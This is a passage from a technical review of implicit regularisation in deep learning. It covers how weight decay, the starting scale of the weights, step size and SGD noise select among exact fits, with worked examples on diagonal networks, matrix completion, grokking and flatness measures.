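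The theorem compares a penalised global minimum with the kernel regime, which doesn't cover every network trained without a penalty. An unpenalised network with small starting weights might also learn the useful features. Wei and colleagues proved that a modified gradient descent finds the penalised minimum in polynomial time for infinitely wide two-layer networks, but they didn't show that ordinary training finds it at finite width. Their modified method in effect keeps re-initialising a tiny fraction of the units.

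They also ran a simulation with 200 training examples and large starting weights, either with no penalty or with a penalty of λ = 0.0005 times the full squared norm. The training error reached zero within 50 steps in both cases. Over the rest of the 20,000 steps, the penalised network moved further from its starting weights and ended with a larger margin and higher test accuracy, while the unpenalised network remained in the kernel regime.

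*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) calculates how long a homogeneous network takes to leave the kernel regime when it starts at a large scale α with a small L2 penalty λ. The penalty shrinks the weights by a factor of about exp(−λt) while their direction hardly changes. The network therefore remains a kernel classifier until time (1/λ) log α, and soon afterwards reaches a stationary point of the margin problem. For α = 100 and λ = 0.0001, the switch comes at a time of about 46,000, measured as steps multiplied by the learning rate, long after the network has fitted its training data.

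### Regression: the starting scale chooses the norm

The effect of the starting scale can be calculated exactly for diagonal linear networks. Such a network computes a linear function Σ βᵢxᵢ in which each coefficient is a product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. As in the model uvx, an L2 penalty on these weights amounts to an L1 penalty on the coefficients, λ Σ |βᵢ|. As λ approaches zero, the penalty selects the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm.

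Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, derived what gradient flow does without the penalty. They wrote each coefficient as βᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ², which is equivalent to a diagonal network with two hidden units per input. They started every p and q at the same value α, so the coefficients were initially zero.

The gradient for pᵢ is proportional to pᵢ itself, so training multiplies pᵢ by exp(sᵢ) and qᵢ by exp(−sᵢ). The vector s is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Therefore

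βᵢ = α²(exp(2sᵢ) − exp(−2sᵢ))

If α is large, small values of s are enough to fit the data, and β is almost proportional to s. β then lies in the span of the training inputs, which makes it the fit with the smallest L2 norm. If α is small, s has to be large, and the exponential magnifies the differences between the entries of s until a few coefficients dominate. In the limit this gives the fit with the smallest L1 norm. For intermediate α, Woodworth and colleagues found the exact function that the solution minimises. It behaves like βᵢ² for coefficients much smaller than α² and almost like |βᵢ| for much larger ones.

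With a single training input (1, 2) and the answer 2, the formula gives these coefficients:

| Starting scale α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (smallest L2 norm) | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 |
| Towards zero (smallest L1 norm) | 0 | 1 |

A vanishing L2 penalty on the weights selects the last row whatever the starting scale.

This example converges quickly because one input is twice the other. With the input (1, 1.1) and the answer 1.1, (0, 1) again has the smallest L1 norm, but α = 0.01 still leaves β₁ at about 0.32. Reducing β₁ to 0.01 requires a starting scale of about 10⁻¹¹. Woodworth and colleagues proved that some problems need exponentially small starting weights. Such small weights also make training slow because zero is a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes.

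The choice of norm affects how much data a network needs. If only r of d coefficients are non-zero, the fit with the smallest L1 norm recovers them from on the order of r log d examples, while the fit with the smallest L2 norm needs on the order of d.

In linear regression, gradient descent finds the exact fit nearest to its starting weights. Woodworth and colleagues showed that this is not true for diagonal networks. The nearest fit has the same two limits as the solution gradient descent reaches, but it approaches the L1 solution at a polynomial rate in α, so it can be much sparser than gradient descent's solution from the same start.

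With three or more layers, the L2 penalty and gradient descent differ even in their limiting solutions. If each coefficient is built from D equal factors, an L2 penalty on the factors is proportional to Σ |βᵢ|^(2/D), which favours sparse solutions more strongly than an L1 penalty does. Gradient flow with squared loss still minimises the L1 norm at every depth as its starting values approach zero. Suppose the exact fits form the line through (0.45, 0.45, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Gradient flow tends to the first point, whose L1 norm is 0.9, compared with 1 for the second. At depth three the penalty selects the second point, because Σ |βᵢ|^(2/3) is 1 there and 1.17 at the first.

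The balance between layers and the network's width matter as well as the scale of the initialisation. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) found that a strong imbalance between the two layers keeps a diagonal network close to the kernel regime even when its weights are small. In the matrix models that Woodworth and colleagues studied, wider networks need smaller initial outputs to leave the kernel regime. In their experiments with ReLU networks, standard initialisations were right at the edge of that regime.

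A smaller parameter norm does not guarantee better predictions either. Lyu and colleagues trained diagonal classifiers from a large initialisation with a small L2 penalty, so that the networks switched from a large L2 margin to a large L1 margin during training. Test accuracy jumped after the switch when the label depended only on the sign of x₁ + x₂ + x₃. When the data came from a classifier with a large L2 margin, test accuracy was perfect before the switch and dropped sharply afterwards.

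### Matrix completion: when every norm grows

Matrix completion is the task of filling in the missing entries of a table. A two-layer linear network models the table as a product of two matrices, W = W₂W₁. An L2 penalty on these factors is equivalent to penalising the nuclear norm of W, which is the sum of its singular values. This is the matrix version of the L1 result, and the nuclear-norm penalty favours low rank as an L1 penalty favours sparse coefficients.

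Lyu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a 3×3 multiplication table with four entries missing. In the kernel regime, the model fills the gaps with zeros. The completion with the smallest nuclear norm has rank one and restores the missing products.

Gunasekar and others conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent from a start near zero finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm without any penalty. If so, the agreement with the L2 penalty would extend to these networks. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, showed that no norm can describe the outcome in general. Their example is a 2×2 matrix with three known entries:

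| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ? | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

The completed matrix has determinant −1 whatever the missing entry is. Under gradient flow from a balanced start, in which adjacent layers have matching singular values, the singular values of the product of the layers slow down as they approach zero and never cross it, so the product's determinant keeps its sign. With ordinary random starts, that determinant is initially positive half the time, however small the starting weights. When it starts positive, the model can't reach any exact completion.

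It can still bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The product of the two diagonal entries has to stay above the product of the other two, which tends to 1. As the bottom-right entry goes to 0, the missing entry must grow without limit. When the loss is 10⁻⁴, the missing entry has an absolute value of at least 68. Every norm of W, including the nuclear norm, goes to infinity too. At the same time, the smaller singular value goes to zero, so W gets ever closer to rank one.

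Minimising the loss with a vanishing L2 penalty sets the missing entry to 0, which gives the completion furthest from rank one. The two methods therefore lead to opposite results on this problem, with gradient flow favouring low rank and the penalty favouring small norm.

The missing entry diverges because the known entry is exactly zero, but the disagreement remains without that zero. If the known 0 becomes 0.1, the missing entry must grow to at least 10 as the loss vanishes under gradient flow from a positive determinant. Filling in exactly 10 gives a rank-one matrix, whereas the completion with the smallest nuclear norm has 0.1 there. Razin and Cohen's bound weakens as the known entry moves further from zero, and it doesn't apply when the starting determinant is negative. In their experiments with finite steps, the missing entry grew as predicted at first and then levelled off, which happened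 later with deeper models and smaller starting weights.

They also tested tensor factorisation, which extends the model to tables with more than two dimensions and corresponds to a type of non-linear network. Gradient descent again tended to find low-rank solutions. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) also concludes that minimising rank may be a more useful description than minimising a norm.

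Norms have described the bias more successfully in classification. *Watch Your Step* still gives Lyu and Li's theorem as the general result for homogeneous networks. For regression with squared loss, it cites impossibility results that Vardi and Shamir proved in 2021 for ReLU networks trained by gradient flow. The difficulty of describing the bias by a norm therefore extends beyond linear networks.

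## What does the noise in SGD penalise?

The noise in SGD discourages weights at which the gradients of different batches differ. If the noise persists after the network fits its data, it can also push the network towards flatter solutions that still fit the data exactly. Neither effect is a penalty on the weight norm, although in some small models the result is the same. Some of what people attribute to noise comes from the step size, which also affects full-batch gradient descent. Gradient flow, the basis of much of the theory so far, has neither batches nor finite steps.

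### What a finite step adds

Gradient flow adjusts its direction continuously, whereas gradient descent computes the gradient once and follows it in a straight line. After a time η, gradient flow from θ reaches

θ − η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L + …

where H is the Hessian. The third term appears because the gradient changes along the way. A gradient descent step has no such term, so it lands in a slightly different place. To find a flow that does pass through that place, one adds a correction of −(η/2)H∇L to the direction of motion, which cancels the third term. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so the correction is itself the downhill direction of a penalty. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, concluded that gradient descent approximately follows gradient flow on the modified loss

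L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

Gradient flow on the modified loss differs from gradient descent by order η³ per step, compared with order η² for gradient flow on L itself. For L = ½θ² and η = 0.1, one step of gradient descent multiplies θ by 0.9, gradient flow on L multiplies it by 0.9048, and gradient flow on the modified loss multiplies it by 0.9003.

The extra term penalises steep slopes in the loss. It is zero at every exact fit, so it can't directly favour one exact fit over another, but it changes the path the weights take and therefore which fit they reach. Barrett and Dherin also proved that local minima of L remain local minima of the modified loss, so the term doesn't help gradient descent escape them.

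The two-weight model f(x) = uvx shows how the path changes. With one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, the error is r = uv − 1 and the modified loss is ½r² + (η/4)(u² + v²)r². The second term is an L2 penalty multiplied by the squared error, so it shrinks as the model fits the example. Gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant, while each step of gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − η²r². Larger steps therefore lead to more balanced weights, which have a smaller norm at an exact fit. Barrett and Dherin saw this in simulations of the same model.

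### What the batches add

*Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) explains that a single step of SGD follows the gradient flow on its batch's loss plus η/4 times the squared norm of that batch's gradient. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) worked out the combined effect of the steps in an epoch where each example appears once, in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*.

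Suppose the epoch has m batches, and batch k has loss Lₖ, gradient gₖ and Hessian Hₖ. By the time SGD uses batch j, the earlier batches have already moved the weights, and each earlier batch k contributes a term η²Hⱼgₖ. Averaged over all orders of the batches, these terms come to (η²/2) Σ Hⱼgₖ, where the sum runs over all pairs with j ≠ k. Gradient flow on L for the same length of time, mη, has the same sum but includes the pairs with j = k. SGD therefore lacks the term (η²/2) Σ Hₖgₖ, and its average path follows the flow on

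L + (η/4m) Σ‖∇Lₖ‖²

The penalty splits into two parts:

(η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4m) Σ‖∇Lₖ − ∇L‖²

The first part penalises steep slopes in the overall loss, just as in full-batch gradient descent. The second penalises weights at which the batch gradients differ from one another. For example, if a model has one weight and two batches give gradients of 3 and −1, the overall gradient is 1. The mean squared batch gradient is 5, of which 1 comes from the overall gradient and 4 from the differences between the batches.

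For small batches drawn at random, the second part is about η/(4B) times the variance of the gradients of individual examples. Halving both the learning rate and the batch size leaves this part unchanged. In experiments by Smith and colleagues, different batch sizes gave similar test accuracy when η/B was the same and the batches weren't too large.

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and that each example appears once per epoch. Its result describes the average over batch orders, so a single run can deviate from it. The learning rate must also be far below the level at which training becomes unstable, and mη must be small enough for terms of order (mη)³ to be negligible. Smith and colleagues call this last assumption extreme. With 50,000 images and batches of 32, m is about 1,560, so a learning rate of 1/64 gives mη ≈ 24.

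They therefore tested the formula on CIFAR-10 with a small Wide-ResNet trained for 6,400 epochs. With ordinary SGD, a learning rate of 1/64 gave the best test accuracy, while 1/1024 gave the best training accuracy. They then fixed the learning rate at 1/512 and added the gradient penalty to the loss, with a separate coefficient in place of η. The best coefficient was again 1/64. With that penalty in the loss, a learning rate of 1/256 gave the best training and test accuracy. This suggests that the gradient penalty accounts for much of the benefit of large learning rates in this network, even outside the range where the derivation is safe. The runs already included an L2 penalty with λ = 0.0005, which evidently hadn't made the gradient penalty redundant.

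A second experiment separated the penalty from the random scatter of the steps. With a larger Wide-ResNet, Smith and colleagues took 16 small steps on each batch before drawing the next. For the same total movement per batch, this leaves the scatter unchanged to first order but divides the penalty by 16. With the learning rate tuned in both cases, test accuracy fell from 93.5% with one step per batch to 88.8% with 16. If the scatter alone produced the benefit, the two methods should have performed about equally well.

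### Drifting along the zero-loss set

Under squared loss, a network that fits every example exactly has zero gradient on every example, and hence on every batch, so SGD stops however sharp the minimum is. The noise can keep selecting among exact fits only if something keeps the gradients nonzero, such as random errors in the labels, a loss that training never brings to zero, or steps too large for the weights to settle.

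Theorists have studied label noise most closely. Label-noise SGD adds a fresh random error of +σ or −σ to the target each time it uses an example. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) explains how these errors affect the weights near an exact fit. The errors keep pushing the weights off the zero-loss set and the loss pulls them back, so they fluctuate around it at a distance of order √η, where η is the learning rate. The loss does not resist movement along the set. If the valley around the set widens in one direction along it, the pull from the loss has a small average component in that direction, and the weights drift that way over many steps.

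In the two-weight model, the drift comes from the same factor, 1 − η²r². Without label noise, r goes to zero and u² − v² stops changing. With label noise, the average of r² is always at least σ². For η = 0.01 and σ = 1, u² − v² therefore shrinks by at least 0.01% per step on average. Starting from the exact fit (10, 0.1), it would fall from about 100 to 1 within roughly 46,000 steps, and the trace of the Hessian from 100 to about 2.2.

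Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved that label-noise SGD comes close to a stationary point of

L + (ησ²/B) R

where R approaches one quarter of the trace of the Hessian as η goes to zero. The quarter comes from the size of the fluctuations. In each direction where the loss is curved, their variance is about ησ²/(2B). A displacement δ in a direction of curvature h costs ½hδ², which averages to hησ²/(4B), and summing over the directions gives the trace. Momentum of 0.9, a common setting that carries over most of the previous step, makes the penalty ten times stronger.

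At larger learning rates, R is no longer proportional to the trace. An eigenvalue h contributes h/4 + ηh²/16 + … to R, so R penalises large eigenvalues disproportionately. At h = 1/η the contribution is 0.35h instead of 0.25h, and it grows without limit as h approaches 2/η.

The first proof, by Blanc and colleagues, covered only η^(−1.6) steps, in which the weights move a distance of order η^0.4 that vanishes as the learning rate shrinks. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, extended the analysis to the order of η⁻² steps, enough for the weights to move substantially. In the limit of small η, the weights move along the zero-loss set down the gradient of the Hessian's trace, at a rate of ¼σ² per η⁻² steps for batches of one example. Their theorem also covers other kinds of noise, which lead to different penalties. Noise of equal size in all directions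 penalises the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's non-zero eigenvalues, and also makes the weights wander at random along the set.

Ordinary batch noise may not correspond to any fixed penalty. Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which mini-batch SGD cycles forever, which could not happen if it were steadily descending a single function.

They also tested the drift on ResNet18 with CIFAR-10, using no weight decay. They started from two exact fits to the training data that generalised poorly. One came from full-batch gradient descent and had 76% test accuracy, and the other came from the random-label procedure of Liu and colleagues and had 48%. The gradient is almost zero at such points, so ordinary SGD barely moves. With 20% of the labels randomly flipped at each step, SGD left both. It matched the test accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start in the first case and came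 within one percentage point of it in the second. Test accuracy rose as the trace of the Hessian fell. Liu and colleagues had largely repaired a similar bad start with an L2 penalty, so persistent noise and weight decay can both move SGD from a poor solution to one that generalises better.

In diagonal linear networks, label noise can make a small initialisation unnecessary. Li and colleagues studied the case where inputs are random and only k of the d coefficients are non-zero. Label-noise SGD with a small enough learning rate recovers the coefficients from on the order of k log d examples, starting from almost any weights, whereas gradient descent in the kernel regime needs on the order of d examples. With 40 examples, each with 100 Gaussian inputs, kernel-regime gradient descent has an expected test error of at least 60% of the error from always predicting zero, however long it trains.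 When all inputs are +1 or −1, the trace of the Hessian in this model is proportional to ‖θ‖², so label noise and a vanishing L2 penalty select the same fit.

### Minima that large steps cannot settle in

A large step can prevent the weights from settling even if the labels are correct. Near a minimum, in a direction of curvature h, gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh at each step. If h exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, and the weights overshoot further each time. With η = 0.1, the limit on h is 20, so in the two-weight model gradient descent could settle at (1, 1), where the largest eigenvalue is 2, but not at (10, 0.1), where it is about 100.

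Random batches make the condition stricter. Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analysed SGD with batches of one example and squared loss near an exact fit. Let δ be the deviation from the fit and g the gradient of the network's output on the chosen example. One step changes δ to δ − η(g·δ)g, and ‖δ‖² by

−2η(g·δ)² + η²‖g‖²(g·δ)²

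The step therefore increases the deviation if ‖g‖² is above 2/η. At an exact fit, the average of ‖g‖² over the examples equals the trace of the Hessian. Wu and Su proved that the fit can be stable under SGD with single examples only if the trace is at most 2/η, whereas gradient descent requires only the largest eigenvalue to be at most 2/η. If the Hessian has 100 eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest are 0, gradient descent is stable up to a learning rate of 2, but SGD with single examples can be stable only up to 0.02.

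This limit doesn't depend on the starting weights and, unlike the modified loss, applies however long training lasts. It rules out sharp minima but doesn't favour the flattest of those that remain. How much it matters in practice depends on whether training comes near it. In 2021 Cohen and others found that in full-batch training the largest eigenvalue often rises to about 2/η and then stays there, a regime they named the edge of stability. With small batches it settles lower. Andreyev and Beneventano found in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) that in this case the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches, settles at 2/η instead. This average is generally larger than the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian, so that eigenvalue stays below 2/η.

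A limit on curvature can also restrict the function that a network learns. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, studied networks with one input, one hidden layer of ReLUs and squared loss. Such a network computes a piecewise linear function f, whose second derivative is zero except at its kinks. They showed that at any exact fit without a kink at a training point, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least 1 + 2∫|f″(x)|g(x)dx, where g is a weight that depends on the training inputs. Since a stable minimum has no eigenvalue above 2/η,

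∫|f″(x)|g(x)dx ≤ 1/η − ½

The left-hand side adds up the changes in slope, each multiplied by g at that point. This sum can be at most 9.5 for η = 0.1 and 1.5 for η = 0.5, so larger steps force smoother functions. The weight g is largest near the middle of the data and zero beyond the outermost training points, where the function can bend freely. The bound also avoids the rescaling problem raised by Dinh and colleagues, because it holds for every choice of weights that computes f. In one run, Mulayoff and colleagues tripled the learning rate when gradient descent was already close to a minimum. The loss jumped, and training ended at a different, smoother exact fit.

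That result requires only finite steps, but Wu and Su identified a case where the random batches matter. In diagonal linear networks, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian roughly corresponds to the largest coefficient, and the trace to the sum of the absolute coefficients, the L1 norm. The stability of gradient descent therefore limits only the size of the largest coefficient, a constraint too weak to prevent overfitting, whereas the stability of SGD limits the L1 norm. But for two-layer ReLU networks, they proved that either stability condition is enough to guarantee good generalisation.

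### Sparser coefficients and smaller subnetworks

Ordinary batch noise can also affect the result while the loss is still falling. In the diagonal networks of Woodworth and colleagues, each coefficient is βᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ², and a smaller starting scale α leads to a sparser fit. Gradient flow keeps the product pᵢqᵢ at its initial value α². A step of SGD on an example with error r multiplies pᵢ by 1 − 2ηrxᵢ and qᵢ by 1 + 2ηrxᵢ, so it multiplies their product by

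1 − 4η²r²xᵢ²

The product shrinks, and SGD ends up roughly where gradient flow would have ended from a smaller initialisation. Full-batch gradient descent also shrinks the product, but by less, because it averages rxᵢ over the examples before squaring, so positive and negative values partly cancel.

*Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) proved, for a continuous-time model of SGD, that the noise shrinks the effective starting scale. The scale shrinks more when more total loss accumulates during training, so slower convergence gives a sparser solution. In an experiment with 40 examples and 100 coefficients, five of them non-zero, SGD generalised better than gradient descent from the same start. Unless there is label noise, the shrinking stops once the model fits its data, so a run from a large starting scale may still end well short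 of the sparsest fit.

In deeper networks, noise can remove whole units. A hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero receives no gradient, and two identical units receive identical gradients, so SGD can never leave either configuration. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) showed that noise can draw the weights towards these configurations, even where the average gradient points away from them.

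Noise in SGD can make a nearly inactive unit collapse towards zero, because the unit's gradient is proportional to its own small weights and the noise therefore multiplies those weights by random factors. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. A typical run has about as many steps of each kind, and one of each multiplies the weight by 0.9. After 100 steps, the weight has typically fallen to about 0.5% of its original size, even though the average factor per step is 1.05. Chen and colleagues found vanishing and duplicate units in trained image networks, and proposed that this simplification is one reason why a long early phase with a large learning rate helps generalisation. An L2 penalty can also leave a network with few active units, but it shrinks every weight directly, whereas collapse requires noise that is strong relative to the average gradient.

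### Estimating the penalty from a training run

Nobody can derive the equivalent penalty for a large network by hand, so Rudoler and colleagues try to measure it in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*. They assume that the trained weights exactly minimise L + R, where L is the loss and R is an unknown penalty. At such a minimum, the gradient of R must cancel the gradient of L, which they can compute. They then choose a family of penalties, such as λ‖θ‖² with unknown λ, and find the member whose gradient comes closest to cancelling that of L. A second version of the method compares the weight updates during training with the gradient of the loss.

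The method worked well for early stopping in linear regression, where Ali and colleagues had already derived the penalty. With ten weights, this penalty is a 10 × 10 symmetric matrix with 55 unknowns, and each run gives only ten equations. Rudoler and colleagues recovered the whole matrix by combining runs on different datasets. They also fitted a diagonal matrix to a single run. This matrix differed from the true one, but retraining with it as an explicit penalty gave the same weights as early stopping. A penalty can therefore reproduce one training result without correctly describing the procedure.

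An L2 penalty described dropout poorly. The team trained 480 classifiers on MNIST with various dropout rates and fitted one L2 coefficient to each. The fitted penalties explained only a small part of the remaining loss gradient. The team then retrained ten of the classifiers from the same starting weights, replacing dropout with the fitted penalty. Median test accuracy was 98.345% with dropout, 97.85% with the L2 penalty and 97.86% with neither. The fitted coefficients were around 10⁻⁹, so the penalty had almost no effect.

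To measure the effect of finite step size, Rudoler and colleagues compared single full-batch steps with an accurate simulation of gradient flow in MNIST networks of various widths, and recovered the coefficient that Barrett and Dherin predicted. For batch noise, they gave a formula for comparing SGD with full-batch updates and illustrated the deviations in a two-parameter model, but didn't fit a penalty. Batch noise is harder to measure from single steps because, at any given weights, the gradient of a random batch equals the full gradient on average. The deviations in single steps therefore average to zero, and a systematic effect appears only over several steps.

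## When do small norm and flatness choose different solutions?

The smallest-norm and flattest solutions differ when a network can fit its data using inputs of different strength, or with hidden units that respond to only a few examples. Weight decay and persistent noise then move the weights in different directions along the zero-loss set. Either direction can lead to better predictions, depending on the data, and flatness alone has predicted generalisation poorly in modern networks.

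### Two ways to move along the zero-loss set

With a small L2 penalty, training has a fast phase and a slow one. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved this for gradient flow as λ goes to zero, in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*. The weights first follow the path they would take without a penalty until they reach the zero-loss set. Then, at times of order 1/λ, they move along this set, always in the direction within it that reduces the norm fastest. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, a time of 1/λ corresponds to 20,000 steps.

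The two-weight linear model from earlier, which fits its one example whenever its weights add up to 2, goes through both phases. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, trained it with weight decay from (−1, 1). Within about ten steps the weights were close to (0, 2), the exact fit nearest to the start. Over the next few hundred steps they moved to about (1, 1), the fit with the smallest norm. The model predicted other sums correctly only after this second move. This delay is a small case of grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. Smaller values of λ gave a closer fit but a longer delay.

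The effect of a small penalty therefore depends on how long training lasts relative to 1/λ. If the training time is fixed, the final weights approach those of unpenalised training as λ goes to zero. If each run continues until the weights stop moving, they approach (1, 1) instead.

Boursier and colleagues also tested the drift in matrix completion. They hid half the entries of a rank-three 20 × 20 matrix and fitted the rest with a product of two matrices, using λ = 0.001. The training loss fell to almost zero by time 1, but the completed matrix had many large singular values and was wrong on the hidden entries. By time 10,000, all but three singular values had decayed towards zero and the matrix matched the original.

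The theorem requires a smooth loss that rises quadratically away from the zero-loss set. The weights must also stay bounded when trained without the penalty, which excludes separable classification. Even then, the weights may settle at a local minimum of the norm on that set rather than the global one. ReLU networks are not smooth, but they can behave similarly. Musat trained small ones on modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a clock. The weight updates aligned most closely with the predicted norm-reducing direction during the delayed fall in test loss.

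Musat's analysis also helps to explain why noise causes a different drift. Near the zero-loss set, the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to the set. At a distance δ, the cosine of its angle with any direction along the set is at most proportional to δ. Its length is also proportional to δ, so its component along the set is of order δ². A small L2 penalty holds the weights at a distance of order λ, where this component is of order λ² and negligible beside the penalty's own gradient, which is of order λ. Under label noise the distance is of order √η, so the component is of order η. Because nothing else acts along the set, this component causes the drift towards a smaller Hessian trace.

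### Two features of different strength

In the model f(x) = uvx, weight decay and label noise can lead to the same solution. If x² averages 1 and the target is x, the Hessian trace of half the squared error at an exact fit equals the squared norm, u² + v². Both methods therefore lead to u = v = 1 or u = v = −1, which give the same function.

This agreement depends on the scale of the input. As an illustration, consider a network with two inputs,

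f = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂

where x₁ = 2z, x₂ = 0.5z, the target is z, and z² averages 1. Both inputs are copies of the target at different scales, so the network can fit the training data through either or both. At an exact fit the Hessian trace is

4(u₁² + v₁²) + ¼(u₂² + v₂²)

while the squared norm counts all four weights equally. With balanced weights, some of the exact fits are:

| Exact fit | Weights | Squared norm | Hessian trace | Output for x₁ = 2, x₂ = −0.5 |
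|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through x₁ alone | u₁ = v₁ = 0.71 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Half through each | u₁ = v₁ = 0.5, u₂ = v₂ = 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Through x₂ alone | u₂ = v₂ = 1.41 | 4 | 1 | −1 |

From almost any exact fit, weight decay leads to a fit through x₁, and label noise with small steps leads to a fit through x₂. In general, fitting through one input of amplitude c requires a squared norm of at least 2/c and a trace of at least 2c. A strong input can be fitted with small weights, but it also magnifies any disturbance to them.

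Training from small weights with neither force also favours x₁. The weights on x₁ initially grow like exp(2t) and those on x₂ like exp(t/2). If all four weights start at 0.01, x₂ supplies only about 0.04% of the output by the time the network fits the data. Label noise would then gradually move the network from x₁ to x₂, which would take roughly 100,000 steps with η = 0.01, σ = 1 and batches of one example.

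Large steps can prevent gradient descent from settling at the fit through x₁, even without noise. The two inputs are proportional, so the Hessian at an exact fit has only one non-zero eigenvalue, which equals the trace. Gradient descent can settle at the fit through x₁ only if η is at most 0.5, but it can settle at the fit through x₂ for any η up to 2.

The networks in the table give identical outputs as long as x₁ = 4x₂. Suppose that in new data x₂ has the same average size but is no longer related to z. The network that uses x₁ still makes no errors, but the one that uses x₂ has a mean squared error of 2, twice that of always predicting zero. If x₁ loses its relation to z instead, the two networks swap results. The training data can't show which change will happen, so neither small norm nor flatness is the right criterion for every problem.

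### When the true feature is weak

An L2 penalty of fixed strength λ can remove a weak feature altogether. In the single-input model with amplitude c, the penalised network produces only the fraction 1 − λ/c of the target, and none of it once λ reaches c. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analysed a classification problem in which the penalty removes the only useful feature.

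Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, a core feature x₁ = εy and d nuisance features z, which are independent Gaussian numbers of variance 1. The core feature determines the label exactly, however small ε is, while the nuisance features contain no information about it. The model is

f = uvx₁ + w·z

and gradient flow minimises

(1/2n) Σ(f − y)² + (λ/2)(u² + v² + ‖w‖²)

over n training examples. The core feature contributes εuv times the label to the output, so the ideal value of εuv is 1. Gning and Dohmatob proved that it converges from almost any start to

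1 − λ/(εq)

or to zero if λ is at least εq. Here q measures how much of the training labels the nuisance features fail to explain. When λ is small and d is below n, it is about 1 − d/n.

One of their experiments used 400 examples, 360 nuisance features and ε = 0.01, which puts the threshold at about λ = 0.001. At that penalty strength, the network never reached the target of 95% test accuracy. By their large-sample formula, reaching 95% requires λ below about 0.00017. The formula gives a final test accuracy of 99.9% for λ = 0.0001, 63% for λ = 0.0005 and 50%, which is chance, for λ = 0.001. If the core feature were ten times as strong, the penalty could be ten times as large.

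Without weight decay, the network still learns the core feature, but late. The nuisance weights adjust within a time of order 1, and they alone can classify about 99.9% of the training examples correctly. The contribution of the core feature grows at a rate proportional to εq. If it starts at 0.1, the formula gives a time of about 1,900 to reach 95% test accuracy. The network keeps learning the core feature because 360 nuisance weights can't fit 400 labels exactly, which leaves some training loss to reduce. Grokking therefore doesn't require weight decay, and in this model it doesn't involve drift along the zero-loss set either.

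With more nuisance features than examples, the nuisance weights can fit every label. Almost no error then remains to strengthen a weak core feature, and weight decay shrinks that feature's contribution until test accuracy is at chance. Preferring a small Hessian trace would not prevent this. Because the model is linear in w, the nuisance features add the same amount to the trace whatever their weights, while the core feature adds ε²(u² + v²). The flattest exact fits therefore also ignore the core feature.

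### The rescaling objection

To test whether flatness predicts generalisation, one must first decide how to measure it. Dinh and colleagues object that rescaling a model's parameters can change sharpness without changing test error. In the model uvx, for example, the settings (u, v) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) differ greatly in sharpness but have the same test error. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) treats this objection as a serious reason to doubt that flatness alone is an intrinsic predictor of generalisation.

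The objection is weaker against claims about where training ends. Label noise would move the weights from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1), so after a long enough drift the trace reflects the function rather than how the weights happened to be scaled. The objection still applies to comparisons of two networks after ordinary training, when the drift may be far from complete.

Other researchers have responded with sharpness measures that don't change under rescaling. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and others introduced in 2021, perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. Increasing u by 1% raises the output of uvx by 1% at both (u, v) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so the two settings are equally sharp. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) showed that adaptive sharpness is also unchanged by the main rescalings in standard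 image networks and transformers. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by ten still alters adaptive sharpness, even though the predicted classes stay the same, so the paper also tested a version that first normalises the scores.

Petzka and others' relative flatness combines the curvature of one chosen layer with the size of that layer's weights. Another approach measures distances between networks' predicted probabilities instead of between their weights. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) defines sharpness this way, using the Fisher information matrix. The exact quantity doesn't change under rescaling, but the estimate used in the paper's experiments can change somewhat.

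### Does flatness predict generalisation?

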